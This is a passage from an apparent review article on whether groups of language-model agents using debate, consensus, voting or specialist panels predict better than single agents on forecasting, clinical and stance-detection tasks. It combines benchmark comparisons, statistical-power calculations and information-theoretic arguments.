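| Pipeline | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | 55,253 | $0.36 |
| Independent ensemble | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | 15,362 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | 49,215 | $0.31 |
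| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 36,015 | $0.23 |
| Consensus | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | 15,113 | $0.10 |

The two designs in which peers revise toward one another had the worst scores. Debate had the same calibration error as the independent ensemble but lower discrimination. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had predicted this before the experiment because they expected pressure to agree to make agents abandon correct minority views. Debate also cost more than twice as much as the ensemble.

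However, none of the ten pairwise differences in Brier score was significant. The smallest p-value was 0.075, and correcting for ten tests would require one below 0.005. Resampling the questions instead gave 95% intervals above zero for the advantage of three designs over consensus, but the 99% intervals all included zero.

The calibration figures are even noisier. With 100 questions spread across ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average calibration error of about 0.017 by chance alone. The measured values, from 0.013 to 0.026, aren't far from that.

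Individual questions had a large influence on the results. One was whether a measure of the oil price would reach $100 in April, which it did. The ensemble gave this a probability of 0.58, while debate gave 0.12 and consensus 0.15. The squared errors on this question account for about 0.006 of debate's 0.011 deficit against the ensemble. Another was whether Renate Reinsve would receive a Best Actress nomination, which she did. Consensus gave this 0.35, while the other four designs gave 0.83 to 0.87. Together, the two questions account for more than two-fifths of the gap between consensus and the ensemble.

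The pipeline's lead comes from an equally narrow set of questions. It scored 0.120 on the 16 economics questions, where the ensemble scored 0.196. On the other five categories combined, the ensemble was slightly ahead, with roughly 0.152 to the pipeline's 0.157. The pipeline could also be overconfident when it lacked information. On a bet about the margin of a Buffalo Bills game, the four other designs stayed at 0.50, but the pipeline went to 0.25 and was wrong.

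This experiment also lacks a single agent that answers in one pass, so it can't show whether any of the groups predicts better than one agent would. It does include a simple baseline, the market price, which every agent could see. Copying the price would have scored 0.152, better than all five designs. Since the agents had no news to add, the test mostly measures how well each design preserves the information already in the price.

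### Why agreement is not evidence of accuracy

If several forecasters disagree, averaging their probabilities improves on the average member by an exact amount. For J forecasts p₁, …, p_J with mean p̄, and an outcome y of 0 or 1,

(p̄ − y)² = (1/J) Σ (pⱼ − y)² − (1/J) Σ (pⱼ − p̄)²

The squared error of a group's mean forecast equals the average squared error of its members' forecasts minus their disagreement, measured as the variance of those forecasts. For example, if two members forecast 0.6 and 0.8 for an event that happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Their mean forecast, 0.7, has a squared error of 0.09, and the difference of 0.01 is the variance.

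If the two forecasters talk and both settle on 0.7, each has an error of 0.09. This improves the average member's score without improving the group's forecast. The group improves only if discussion moves the mean toward the outcome, and a smaller spread doesn't show which way the mean moved. If both had settled on 0.3, they would agree just as fully, but each would have an error of 0.49. A study that scores individual agents after a debate can therefore find a gain that simply averaging their original forecasts would have provided. That gain can be small. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), the average of the models' soccer forecasts beat the average member by 0.0047.

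Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, shows how easily agreement can become the goal. In this controlled study, three agents, two of them very small models, estimated the effect of 20 events on US inflation. They worked for two rounds under four protocols, with five runs per event. The measure of "consensus formation" was the proportional fall in the variance of the agents' forecasts between the rounds, with any rise counted as zero. It averaged:

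- 0.325 when agents could not see one another's messages
- 0.359 when they saw messages from the previous round
- 0.434 when they saw earlier messages from the same round
- 0.647 when a judge model also ranked the agents and silenced the lowest-ranked one

Only the last protocol differed significantly from no interaction. The value was 0.325 even without interaction, partly because the formula counts random falls in variance but not random rises. Silencing an agent may also remove an outlying forecast without persuading anyone. Zargari Marandi recommends the last protocol when consensus is the priority, but never scored the forecasts against actual inflation, so the study provides no evidence that that protocol is more accurate.

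Agents can also agree without any discussion, because they read the same sources. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models from different companies separately forecast all 104 matches. The models chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, but each was right in only 65% to 68%. Unanimous picks were right about two-thirds of the time, no better than a single model's usual record, so the four forecasts were closer to one repeated forecast than to four independent ones. The models' probabilities closely followed the betting odds, and none had a better Brier score than the market.

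Agreement among agents can rise even as their accuracy falls, as an experiment using a logic puzzle with a known answer shows. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave each agent a real person's initial answer to the puzzle, then let the agents discuss it. With a DeepSeek model in reasoning mode, 96% of groups reached full agreement, and 84% of all groups agreed on the correct answer. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with ordinary words, full agreement rose to 98.7%, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

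### Do better arguments give better results?

Researchers sometimes judge a discussion by the quality of its reasoning, which they can measure before the outcome is known. *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with simulated investments. Agents with roles such as macroeconomic or technical analyst proposed a portfolio of stocks, criticised one another's proposals and revised them. GPT-5 rated their reasoning for logic, evidence, attention to alternatives and causal argument. The simulation then held each portfolio for three months, using historical prices.

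Across 210 runs, the ratings of reasoning quality had almost no correlation with returns (r = 0.03) or with the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk (r = 0.07). When two runs of the same scenario had different ratings, the better-rated run did not tend to earn more. More detailed prompts raised the average rating from 0.72 to 0.84 but did not consistently raise returns. The debating groups beat a portfolio split equally among all the stocks 33% of the time.

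These correlations are a weaker test than 210 independent runs would provide, because the runs reuse 35 market scenarios. Most of the ratings also lie close together, with a standard deviation of 0.023 around a mean of 0.837, so they can't predict much. Stock returns are very noisy, and the models may have memorized how some stocks performed, since the scenarios cover 2021 to 2025.

Forecasting tournaments provide stronger evidence that good reasoning goes with accuracy. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports that a score for the quality of a forecaster's explanation was the strongest predictor of an individual forecast's accuracy. But the score added little when the researchers used it to combine many forecasts, especially by the median, which already limits the influence of poor ones. Reasoning quality may therefore help identify a good forecaster without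 making a group's combined forecast much more accurate.

Huang and colleagues also compared a single agent with three specialists whose portfolios they averaged without discussion. With basic prompts, the single agent returned 4.29% per quarter and the specialists 4.16%. Prompts that demanded causal reasoning raised the specialists' return to 4.63%, but the single agent did not get those prompts in this comparison. Adding a round of critique and revision made the portfolios less volatile but tended to lower returns and the Sharpe ratio.

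In a separate experiment, two agents achieved a Sharpe ratio 0.14 higher (p = 0.028) when they were limited in how far they could revise their portfolios after discussion. This fits the idea that agents gave up useful views too readily. However, the gain was only 0.04 with three agents (p = 0.53), and the two-agent result was one of many that Huang and colleagues tested.

### How many questions does a fair test need?

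The required number depends on the size of the difference, d, and on how much the difference varies from question to question. If s is the standard deviation of that variation, a test with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference needs about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

questions. Halving the difference quadruples the number. The next table applies the formula to the changes in Brier score that Schneider and Schramm measured.

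| Group and information | s | Questions to detect 0.02 | Questions to detect 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, shared | 0.051 | 50 | 200 |
| One model, shared | 0.061 | 70 | 290 |
| Mixed, distributed | 0.102 | 200 | 820 |
| One model, distributed | 0.123 | 300 | 1,190 |

With 202 questions, their experiment could reliably detect a Brier change of 0.01 in only one of the four conditions, the one that gave a significant result. Log loss varies more, so detecting a change of 0.02 would take about 270 questions in that condition and 740 to 1,860 in the two conditions with identical models. The small losses in accuracy in those two conditions therefore don't show whether discussion harms forecasts by groups of identical models.

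Comparing a forecaster with a market takes a similar number of questions. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a companion paper, gives the variance of the difference between their Brier scores on one question as 4q(1 − q)(b − p)², where b is the market price, p is the forecast and q is the event's true chance. If q is 0.5 and the forecasts differ from the price by 0.15, the standard deviation s is 0.15. Detecting an advantage of 0.02 then takes 348 questions, and detecting one of 0.01 takes 1,392. These figures assume a one-sided test, which looks only for an advantage. A two-sided test needs about 440 and 1,770.

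Differences in accuracy are harder to detect between separate designs than between two stages of one discussion. From their 100-question results, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov projected that confirming the gaps between consensus and the other designs would take 387 to 483 questions after correction for multiple tests. Confirming the gap between debate and the independent ensemble would take roughly 1,900 to 2,500. They also estimated that if a 100-question study found a statistically significant gap between two designs other than consensus, it would typically overstate that gap by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5. These estimates assume independent questions, so a study that asked several questions about the same election would need more.

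Small samples can also make a group look as good as a strong rival. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) found in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* that the combined forecasts of 12 language models on 31 questions were statistically indistinguishable from those of 925 people. Even with the variation in the table above, a test of that size could reliably detect only Brier differences of at least about 0.026 to 0.062, which are larger than any effect of discussion that Schneider and Schramm measured.

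## Does collaboration help predict patient outcomes and other labels from records?

On health records, a group of agents often predicts better than a single pass by the same model, so this evidence looks more favourable to collaboration than the results for exam questions and forecasts. But the groups usually have no lead over a stronger single model, and conventional models trained on past patients generally predict better than either. The groups in these studies also make several times as many model calls as the single agents.

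### Scoring predictions of rare outcomes

Most patients survive a hospital stay, so a system can be highly accurate by predicting that everyone will. In the main test by Hou, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction*, 19% of patients died, and predicting survival for all of them gave an accuracy of 80.8%. Researchers therefore use other measures:

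- **Sensitivity and specificity.** Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of the other patients whom it leaves unflagged.
- **F1.** If P is precision, the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and R is sensitivity, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each label. Predicting survival for everyone gives an F1 of 0 for deaths and 89.4% for survivals, so the macro F1 is 44.7%.
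- **AUROC.** The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve is the chance that a random patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking 100%.
- **AUPRC.** The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average precision as the system flags more and more patients. Random guessing scores about the same as the outcome's frequency.

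To see how AUROC works, suppose two patients who die had predicted risks of 0.7 and 0.3, and two who survive had 0.4 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a patient who dies with one who survives. The patient who dies had the higher predicted risk in three of them, so the AUROC is 75%.

A model can have a high AUROC and still produce many false alarms. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) tested XGBoost, a conventional method that combines many decision trees, on intensive-care records in which only 8.1% of the patients died. XGBoost had an AUROC of 85.5% but an AUPRC of 33.2%.

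### Groups compared with better models and trained models

*MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three groups on three tasks, each with 200 patients. Two were to predict death in hospital and readmission within 30 days, using MIMIC-IV, a large critical-care database. The third was to predict deaths among COVID-19 patients at Tongji Hospital.

The language models were given each record as text, with units and reference ranges for the measurements, but no example patients. In MedAgents and ReConcile, agents discuss the case, while ColaCare imitates a meeting of hospital specialists. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, and ReConcile also used two Qwen models. The table gives AUROC in percent.

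| System | Type | MIMIC-IV death | MIMIC-IV readmission | Tongji death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Single agent (base model) | 76.9 | 62.7 | 89.7 |
| MedAgents | Group | 81.5 | 67.6 | 88.2 |
| ReConcile | Group | 77.8 | 68.9 | 93.6 |
| ColaCare | Group | 82.9 | 68.9 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4o | Single agent | 86.0 | 62.7 | 95.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Single agent | 84.0 | 73.9 | 85.6 |
| XGBoost | Trained | 64.6 | 64.2 | 98.1 |
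| AdaCare | Trained | 94.3 | 82.3 | 99.0 |

The groups beat their base model in seven of nine comparisons, by up to 6.2 points. On every task, though, at least one single language model beat all three groups. That model varied by task, and GPT-4o led at predicting deaths but did worse than every group on readmission. The ranking also depends on the measure. ReConcile had the highest AUPRC of any language-model system on readmission, at 49.2% compared with 43.6% for DeepSeek-R1.

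These estimates are imprecise. ColaCare scored 6.0 points higher than its base model at predicting deaths in MIMIC-IV, but each score has a standard error of more than four points. A decision tree that ranked patients almost at random had an AUPRC of 10.5% on this task, which suggests only about 20 of the 200 patients died.

The comparison with the base model also used unequal compute, because the single agent made one pass with no vote. On medical exam questions in the same study, MedAgents scored 85.3% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 77.5% with a bare prompt, but DeepSeek-V3 reached 87.3% when it reasoned step by step and 89.9% with a vote over such answers. Zhu and colleagues did not try voting on the health records, so extra reasoning, rather than discussion, may account for some of the groups' lead there.

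Health records also differ from exam questions because much of the evidence is numerical and changes over time. AdaCare, a neural network designed for sequences of measurements, learns from the outcomes of earlier patients. On both MIMIC-IV tasks, all five sequence models in the study beat every language model, alone or in a group. XGBoost, which received only the latest visit, did worse than every group on both tasks. A conventional method therefore needs a suitable design and the patient's history to do well.

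Newer language models may have narrowed this gap. *MedAgentBoard* dates from 2025, and *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (2026) compares GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a trained model on two benchmarks. Both language models were worse than the trained model at predicting death on one benchmark and better on the other.

*PHO-Agents* combines a trained model of the numerical record with a debate among "doctor" agents, and reports better predictions than either a single agent or a version without the trained model.

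### Dividing long material between roles

Hou and colleagues tested whether a group makes better use of extra material than one agent does. Their system has three roles:

1. A risk analyst compares the patient's record with that of a similar patient who had the outcome.
2. A protective analyst makes the same comparison with a similar patient who did not have it. Neither analyst knows the outcome of its comparison patient.
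3. An integrator reads the original record and both analyses, searches for more medical knowledge and gives a probability. The system flags the patient if this exceeds 0.5.

The analysts also receive retrieved medical texts. The next table shows results, in percent, for predicting deaths in MIMIC-IV. The large model is gpt-oss-120B, and the small one is Qwen2.5-7B.

| System | Added material | Macro F1 | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
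|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single large model | None | 58.3 | 24.2 | 90.7 | 76.3 |
| Single large model | Medical texts | 37.7 | 17.9 | 55.8 | – |
| Single large model | Texts and similar patients | 52.8 | 22.1 | 83.4 | 63.8 |
| Group of large models | Texts and similar patients | 54.4 | 14.7 | 94.0 | 73.0 |
| Group with small integrator | Texts and similar patients | 58.8 | 61.1 | 67.6 | 70.6 |

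Adding medical texts to the single agent's prompt cut its F1 from 58.3 to 37.7. With the texts, it flagged 44% of the survivors but only 18% of the patients who died, which is worse than flagging patients at random. But the same texts raised the large model's F1 on both readmission tasks.

With the same added material, the group of large models had an AUROC about nine points higher than the single agent's. It also separated the patients better, with an average predicted risk 12 percentage points higher for patients who died than for survivors, compared with 7 points for the single agent. But the single agent with no added material had a gap of 17 points and the best AUROC. Adding the material therefore made the single agent's predictions worse, and using a group recovered part of that loss.

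The version with a small integrator had the highest F1 in this table, by half a point. Hou and colleagues explain that the small model flags patients at a lower level of illness, so it catches more deaths but raises more false alarms. A single agent could do the same by flagging patients at a probability below 0.5, and its better ranking of patients suggests it would raise fewer false alarms for the same sensitivity. The group also makes four model calls per patient, and the study has no voting baseline.

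The small integrator's lower threshold hurt its predictions where deaths were rarer. In the older MIMIC-III database, where 5.4% of the patients died, this version had a macro F1 of 30.2%, well below the 48.6% for predicting that everyone would survive. Most methods were little better than chance at ranking patients by their risk of readmission. A simple classifier using the recorded diagnoses, procedures and drugs had an AUROC of only 59% on MIMIC-IV and 48% on MIMIC-III (guessing would give 50%), so the records may contain little information that would help any group of models predict readmission.

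A study of headaches found similar results with long prompts. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 90 published cases to test whether models could identify seven warning signs that a headache has a dangerous cause. In the multi-agent system, an orchestrator reads the case and sends it to the relevant specialist agents, each of which gives a yes-or-no answer about one sign. Prompts contained either a short question or detailed criteria from clinical guidelines. The table gives F1 scores.

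| Model | Single, question | Single, guidelines | Group, question | Group, guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-30b | 0.542 | 0.495 | 0.563 | 0.605 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.474 | 0.459 | 0.469 | 0.568 |
| Qwen-14b | 0.568 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.603 |
| Qwen-8b | 0.557 | 0.520 | 0.376 | 0.594 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.530 | 0.508 | 0.408 | 0.519 |

With short questions, four of the five models did worse as a group than alone, so the group architecture did not guarantee a gain by itself. Guidelines lowered the score of every model working alone but raised the score of every group. The best group setting beat the best single-agent setting for every model except Llama, which did best alone.

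The specialists in this system never receive one another's answers, so its gains come from asking about one sign at a time, each with a short set of criteria, rather than from discussion. The group uses more model calls than the single agent, and with only 90 cases, differences of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance.

*A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications* reports an AUROC of 84.2% for GPT-5 with both medical team roles and example patients, significantly better than GPT-5 with neither. Because both were added at once, this comparison cannot show how much the roles contributed.

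### Panels chosen for each patient

*One Panel Does Not Fit All* reports the most consistent gains over a single agent. Its task is to read a hospital note with the diagnoses masked and pick the correct ones from a list of 6 to 12, of which one to three are right. An "attending physician" agent makes an initial judgment and recruits three specialists suited to the case. For each diagnosis, every specialist votes to keep it, reject it or abstain, and quotes evidence from the note. The system then settles each diagnosis by one of three rules:

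- If the specialists who voted agree and outnumber those who abstained, their decision stands.
- If they agree but do not outnumber the abstainers, the attending physician's initial judgment stands.
- If some vote to keep the diagnosis and others to reject it, the attending physician rereads the note, weighs the specialists' evidence and decides.

The next table gives macro F1 in percent on 2,000 notes. "Identical agents" is a majority vote among agents with the same instructions.

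| Model | Single agent | Self-consistency | Identical agents | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.7 | 78.9 | 85.8 | 87.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.8 | 76.4 | 74.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.0 | – | – | 91.3 |

The study roughly matched the panel and self-consistency on tokens, but self-consistency was still a weak baseline because all model calls ran at temperature 0, a setting that removes nearly all the randomness from a model's choice of words. Ten samples at that setting are nearly identical, so a vote among them can correct few errors. On Llama, self-consistency used 19,079 tokens per note for its ten samples and barely improved on the single agent, while the panel did better with 15,458.

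The prompts also differed. The single agent lists the diagnoses it accepts, while the identical agents must decide on every candidate and reject any with weak evidence. On Llama, this change accompanied a gain of 7.2 points, out of the panel's total gain of 8.8. Since the identical agents also ran at temperature 0, the prompt probably explains most of the 7.2 points, and a single agent with the same prompt might have scored nearly as well.

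That explanation does not hold for GPT-OSS-20B, where the identical agents did worse than the single agent. The panel had its strongest result on this model, beating every alternative by at least 5.7 points. On Gemma, a simpler design with one critic scored 85.6%, slightly above the panel. With GPT-5.4, the most capable model, the panel found the exact set of diagnoses in 75.65% of notes and the single agent in 74.65%, a difference of 20 notes out of 2,000.

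### Agents that plan and use tools

Giving agents tools as well as roles has produced larger gains on some clinical tasks, but it required far more resources. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenManus, an agent system that can browse the web and run code, with Llama-4, the model it runs on. In one test, the systems had to question a simulated patient before giving a diagnosis.

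| System | Correct diagnoses | Tokens per case | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 alone | 51.4% | about 14,600 | 32 |
| OpenManus | 48.1% | 92,954 | 39 |
| OpenManus with a medical prompt | 56.5% | 142,316 | 55 |
| The same, with encouragement to use tools | 60.3% | 168,957 | 69 |

The best version led by 8.9 points with almost 12 times as many tokens, but the difference was not statistically significant. On 862 difficult medical questions, OpenManus scored 30.3%, significantly better than Llama-4's 23.2%, but used about 100 times as many tokens. GPT-4.1 scored 28.8% in a single pass, not significantly different from OpenManus, and used 274 tokens per question compared with OpenManus's 29,150. Liu and colleagues did not test a single agent with the larger token budget.

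### Ranking patients is different from estimating their risk

Doctors often need a probability that they can weigh against the risks of treatment, and a system can rank patients perfectly while giving useless probabilities. Suppose that 10% of patients die, and a system predicts a risk of 0.6 for everyone who dies and 0.5 for everyone who survives. Its AUROC is 100%, but its Brier score is 0.241. Predicting a risk of 0.1 for every patient would give a much better Brier score of 0.09.

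The Brier skill score directly compares a system with a simple forecast that gives everyone the average rate. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the system's Brier score to the simple forecast's, so a negative value means the system does worse. In *Handling and Interpreting Missing Modalities in Patient Clinical Trajectories* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained to predict deaths in MIMIC-IV had a skill score of −0.10. A different pretraining method raised this to 0.05, while calibration error barely changed, from 0.137 to 0.135. These results are for trained models, not groups of prompted agents. The studies of clinical groups described above mostly report AUROC, F1 or accuracy, so they don't show whether collaboration makes stated risks more reliable.

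### Stance detection and startup evaluation

Stance detection, a similar problem outside medicine, is the task of deciding whether an author supports, opposes or is neutral toward something. *Stance Detection with Collaborative Role-Infused LLM-Based Agents* (2023) introduced COLA, in which agents playing a linguist, a subject specialist and a social media expert analyse a text. A separate agent then argues for each possible stance, and a judge decides. The paper reports gains over several underlying models, and removing the debate reduced performance more than removing the analysis did.

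Later comparisons are much less favourable. *A Systematic Comparison of Prompting and Multi-Agent Methods for LLM-based Stance Detection* (2026) compares COLA and another debate method with three ways of prompting a single model, using 15 models and 14 subtasks. Single-model prompting consistently did better, according to a summary by the news site NeuronFeed, while the debate methods needed 7 to 12 times as many calls.

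COLA did even worse in *ControBench* (2026), where the task is to predict a user's overall stance from long online discussions. With GPT-4o-mini, its macro F1 was 42.5% on Trump, 38.2% on abortion and 19.4% on religion. The same model with a direct prompt scored 22 to 32 points higher. COLA was designed for single tweets, so the test does not show that debate is always this harmful. Specialised groups may still help with other material. *MM-StanceDet* (2026) reports strong results on posts that combine text and images, and attributes part of them to an agent that looks for conflicts between the two, as in irony.

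Startup evaluation resembles clinical prediction because success is uncommon and takes years to observe. *DIALECTIC* (Bae, Malberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects facts about a company and writes arguments for and against investing. The system then criticises, scores and refines the arguments over several rounds, and ranks companies by the difference between the two sides' scores. Bae and colleagues tested it on 259 startups from venture capital funds' watchlists, 25% of which later raised a substantial further funding round.

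On the 130 startups held back for the final test, the system's AUPRC was 24.2%, about the same as a random ranking. Its precision was similar to a single plain prompt's. On the other 129 startups, which the researchers used to choose the system's settings, AUPRC improved through two rounds of refinement and fell from the third round on, even as argument-quality scores kept rising. Bae and colleagues also report that the system matches the precision of human investors, but those investors had backed only six of the 259 companies, and two of the six succeeded.

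## Can discussion add information when every agent has read the same input?

Discussion cannot add information for an ideal reader. If every agent has read the same question or record, their messages contain nothing about the answer that the input lacked, and an ideal reader would already have extracted everything useful from that input. This is the main theoretical reason to expect a single agent to match a group. But language models are far from ideal readers, so we can't tell from the theory alone which system predicts better.

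### The data processing inequality

The entropy of an outcome Y, written H(Y), measures how uncertain it is. A yes-or-no outcome with equal odds has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. Apart from a change of units, it is the lowest expected log loss a forecaster who sees X can achieve. For an outcome with even odds, a test that is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits of information, a test that is right 60% of the time provides only 0.03 bits, and one that is right half the time provides none.

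Now let C be the full context that a single agent reads, and let M be messages that other agents write from C. The agents may choose their words partly at random, as language models do, provided the randomness has no connection with Y. The data processing inequality then states that

I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

A summary of a patient's record can leave out a blood test, for example, but it can't supply a result that the record never contained. The proof is short. Someone who has C learns nothing more about Y from M, so C and M together carry I(Y;C). They also carry the information in M plus whatever C adds to it. Therefore

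I(Y;C) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;C|M)

The last term is the information that the messages left out, and it cannot be negative.

More information doesn't always mean fewer mistakes, though, so a claim about error rates needs a separate proof. Suppose one test reveals a yes-or-no outcome half the time and otherwise gives no result, while another always gives a result and is right 80% of the time. The first test provides more information (0.50 bits against 0.28), but a person who guesses whenever it gives no result will be right only 75% of the time.

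### Why messages cannot lower the best error rate

Tran and Kiela prove it by simulation:

1. Let P(C) be the lowest error rate that any decision rule can achieve from C, and P(M) the lowest that any rule can achieve from M.
2. Take any rule that answers from M.
3. Build a rule that answers from C. It generates messages from C with the same probabilities as the group, then applies the rule from step 2 to those messages.
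4. For every true outcome, the new rule gives each answer exactly as often as the old one, so the two rules have the same error rate.
5. Every error rate that is achievable from M is therefore achievable from C, which means that P(C) ≤ P(M).

When the context is c, the group writes message m with probability q(m|c), and the old rule gives answer ŷ with probability δ(ŷ|m). The new rule therefore gives ŷ with probability Σₘ q(m|c) δ(ŷ|m).

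Step 3 lets the reader of C simulate every agent in the group, however much computation that takes. Tran and Kiela present the result as an argument about systems with equal thinking budgets, but their proof doesn't include a budget. In their experiments, which are separate evidence, the single agent usually matched or beat the groups.

### How a vote loses evidence

Suppose three readings of a yes-or-no outcome are right with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The two answers are equally likely beforehand, and the readings make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is right when at least two of the readings are:

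0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.756 + 0.036 = 0.792

An ideal reader who knows each reading's reliability does better by always following the strong one, which is right 90% of the time. Even when both weak readings disagree with it, the odds favour the strong reading by 4 to 1, because its own odds are 9 to 1 and each weak reading divides them by 1.5.

| The two weak readings | How often | Chance that the strong reading is right | Majority vote |
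|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree with the strong one | 34% | 95.3% | Follows the strong reading |
| One agrees, one disagrees | 48% | 90.0% | Follows the strong reading |
| Both disagree with the strong one | 18% | 80.0% | Overrules the strong reading |

The vote fails in the last row because it counts a strong reading and a weak one equally. The weak readings never change the ideal reader's answer, but they improve its probability estimates, lowering the expected Brier score from 0.090 with the strong reading alone to 0.087 with all three. For someone who sees only the result of the vote, the best estimate of the probability that it is correct is 0.792, which gives an expected score of 0.165.

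### Voting and debate as garbling

The statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result in 1953, which covers every way of scoring a decision. One source of evidence is a garbling of another if someone could reproduce it from the other's signals by adding noise or dropping detail, without looking at the outcome. If the original source gives signal d with probability σ(d|s) when the outcome is s, the garbled source gives signal d′ with probability

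σ′(d′|s) = Σ_d κ(d,d′) σ(d|s)

where κ(d,d′) is the chance that d turns into d′, and is the same for every outcome. Blackwell's theorem states that one source is a garbling of another exactly when every ideal decision-maker does at least as well with the original, whatever the prior odds and the costs of different mistakes. The result therefore applies to the Brier score and log loss, and also to a hospital that considers a missed death worse than a false alarm. Of the two tests described earlier, the one that often gives no result and the one that is right 80% of the time, neither is a garbling of the other, so which is better depends on the score.

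In *Multi-agent decision making*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) apply the theorem to groups of different models. The models all read the same question, but each has its own training data as private information. The outcome of any vote, weighted average or debate among them is a garbling of their pooled private information. The proof for debate goes round by round. An agent's first answer depends only on its own information. Its second answer also depends on the other agents' first answers, and therefore on the pooled information, as does its answer in every later round.

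This theorem compares the group only with the pool, so it does not settle whether a debate beats its best member. In the example of the three readings, the vote does worse than the strong reading alone but much better than either weak reading. No one can simply give one model the training data of several others, so the pool is a theoretical limit.

### Multiplying probabilities instead of counting votes

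Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues approximate that limit by combining each model's posterior, the probability it gives to each answer after taking account of its evidence. If all answers are equally likely beforehand, and the agents' information is independent once the true answer is fixed, then for J agents

Pr(y | x, d₁, …, d_J) ∝ Pr(y | x, d₁) × … × Pr(y | x, d_J)

where x is the question, y is an answer and dⱼ is agent j's private information. In the hardest case of the example, the strong reading gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and each weak one gives it 0.4. The products are 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 for "yes" and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 for "no". Scaled to add up to one, they give "yes" a probability of 0.8, the same as the ideal reader's.

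The method samples five responses from each model. A separate language model scores how strongly each response supports each answer option, and a small neural network, trained on a few hundred labelled examples, turns the scores into calibrated probabilities. For each option, the method averages the probabilities over each model's five responses and multiplies the averages across models. It then picks the option with the largest product.

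Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues tested this on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy averaged over six sets of multiple-choice questions, and token counts from one of those sets, which contains medical entrance exam questions.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model for each set | 69.6 | – |
| Majority vote, one answer per model | 71.7 | 951 |
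| Product of posteriors without calibration | 72.4 | – |
| Self-consistency, five answers per model | 74.0 | 4,853 |
| Best debate version for each set | 75.1 | 6,386 to 23,095 |
| Product of posteriors | 76.3 | 4,862 |

The product of posteriors had the highest accuracy on all six sets. On three of them, it beat the best debate by about one question, but the comparison favored debate because its best version was picked from twelve after the results were known. Debate also used more tokens.

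The labelled examples probably account for much of the method's advantage over self-consistency, which used none. Without calibration, the product did worse than self-consistency on five of the six sets. Calibration also helped with five copies of one model, where the method uses a single posterior and has nothing to pool. In that case the method beat a majority vote by 3.9 points for Qwen-7B and 3.5 points for Llama-8B. Pooling mattered as well, since the calibrated posterior of the best single model in the mixed group averaged only 71.6%.

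The independence assumption is a bigger problem for forecasts than for labels. If five models with the same training data each give an answer a probability of 0.8, they may all be relying on the same evidence, in which case the right forecast is still 0.8. The normalized product would be 0.999. The chosen answer doesn't change, but the log loss would be much higher if that answer were wrong. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that shared training data makes the product overconfident, but their calibration tests cover only single models, not the pooled probability.

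### Networks of agents and a central decision-maker

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves a similar limit for almost any arrangement of agents. The March 2026 version models a group as a network without loops, in which evidence enters at some points and agents pass messages to one another. Debate fits this description if each agent in each round counts as a separate point. No such network has a lower expected loss than a central decision-maker who sees all the same evidence, updates probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss.

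The evidence here includes anything an agent looks up while working. If a group can search the web and the single agent can't, the group may win only because it can search. Ao and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems with the same outside information and the same limit on what reaches the final stage.

They also calculate how much less accurately a decision-maker predicts when it reads messages instead of the evidence. Let p_C be the ideal probability given the evidence and p_M the ideal probability given only the messages. For a yes-or-no outcome, reading only the messages worsens the expected Brier score by the average of (p_C − p_M)². For the three readings, this average is 0.077, which matches the difference between the scores of 0.165 and 0.087, apart from rounding. About four-fifths of this difference comes from the 18% of cases in which two weak readings outvote the strong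 one.

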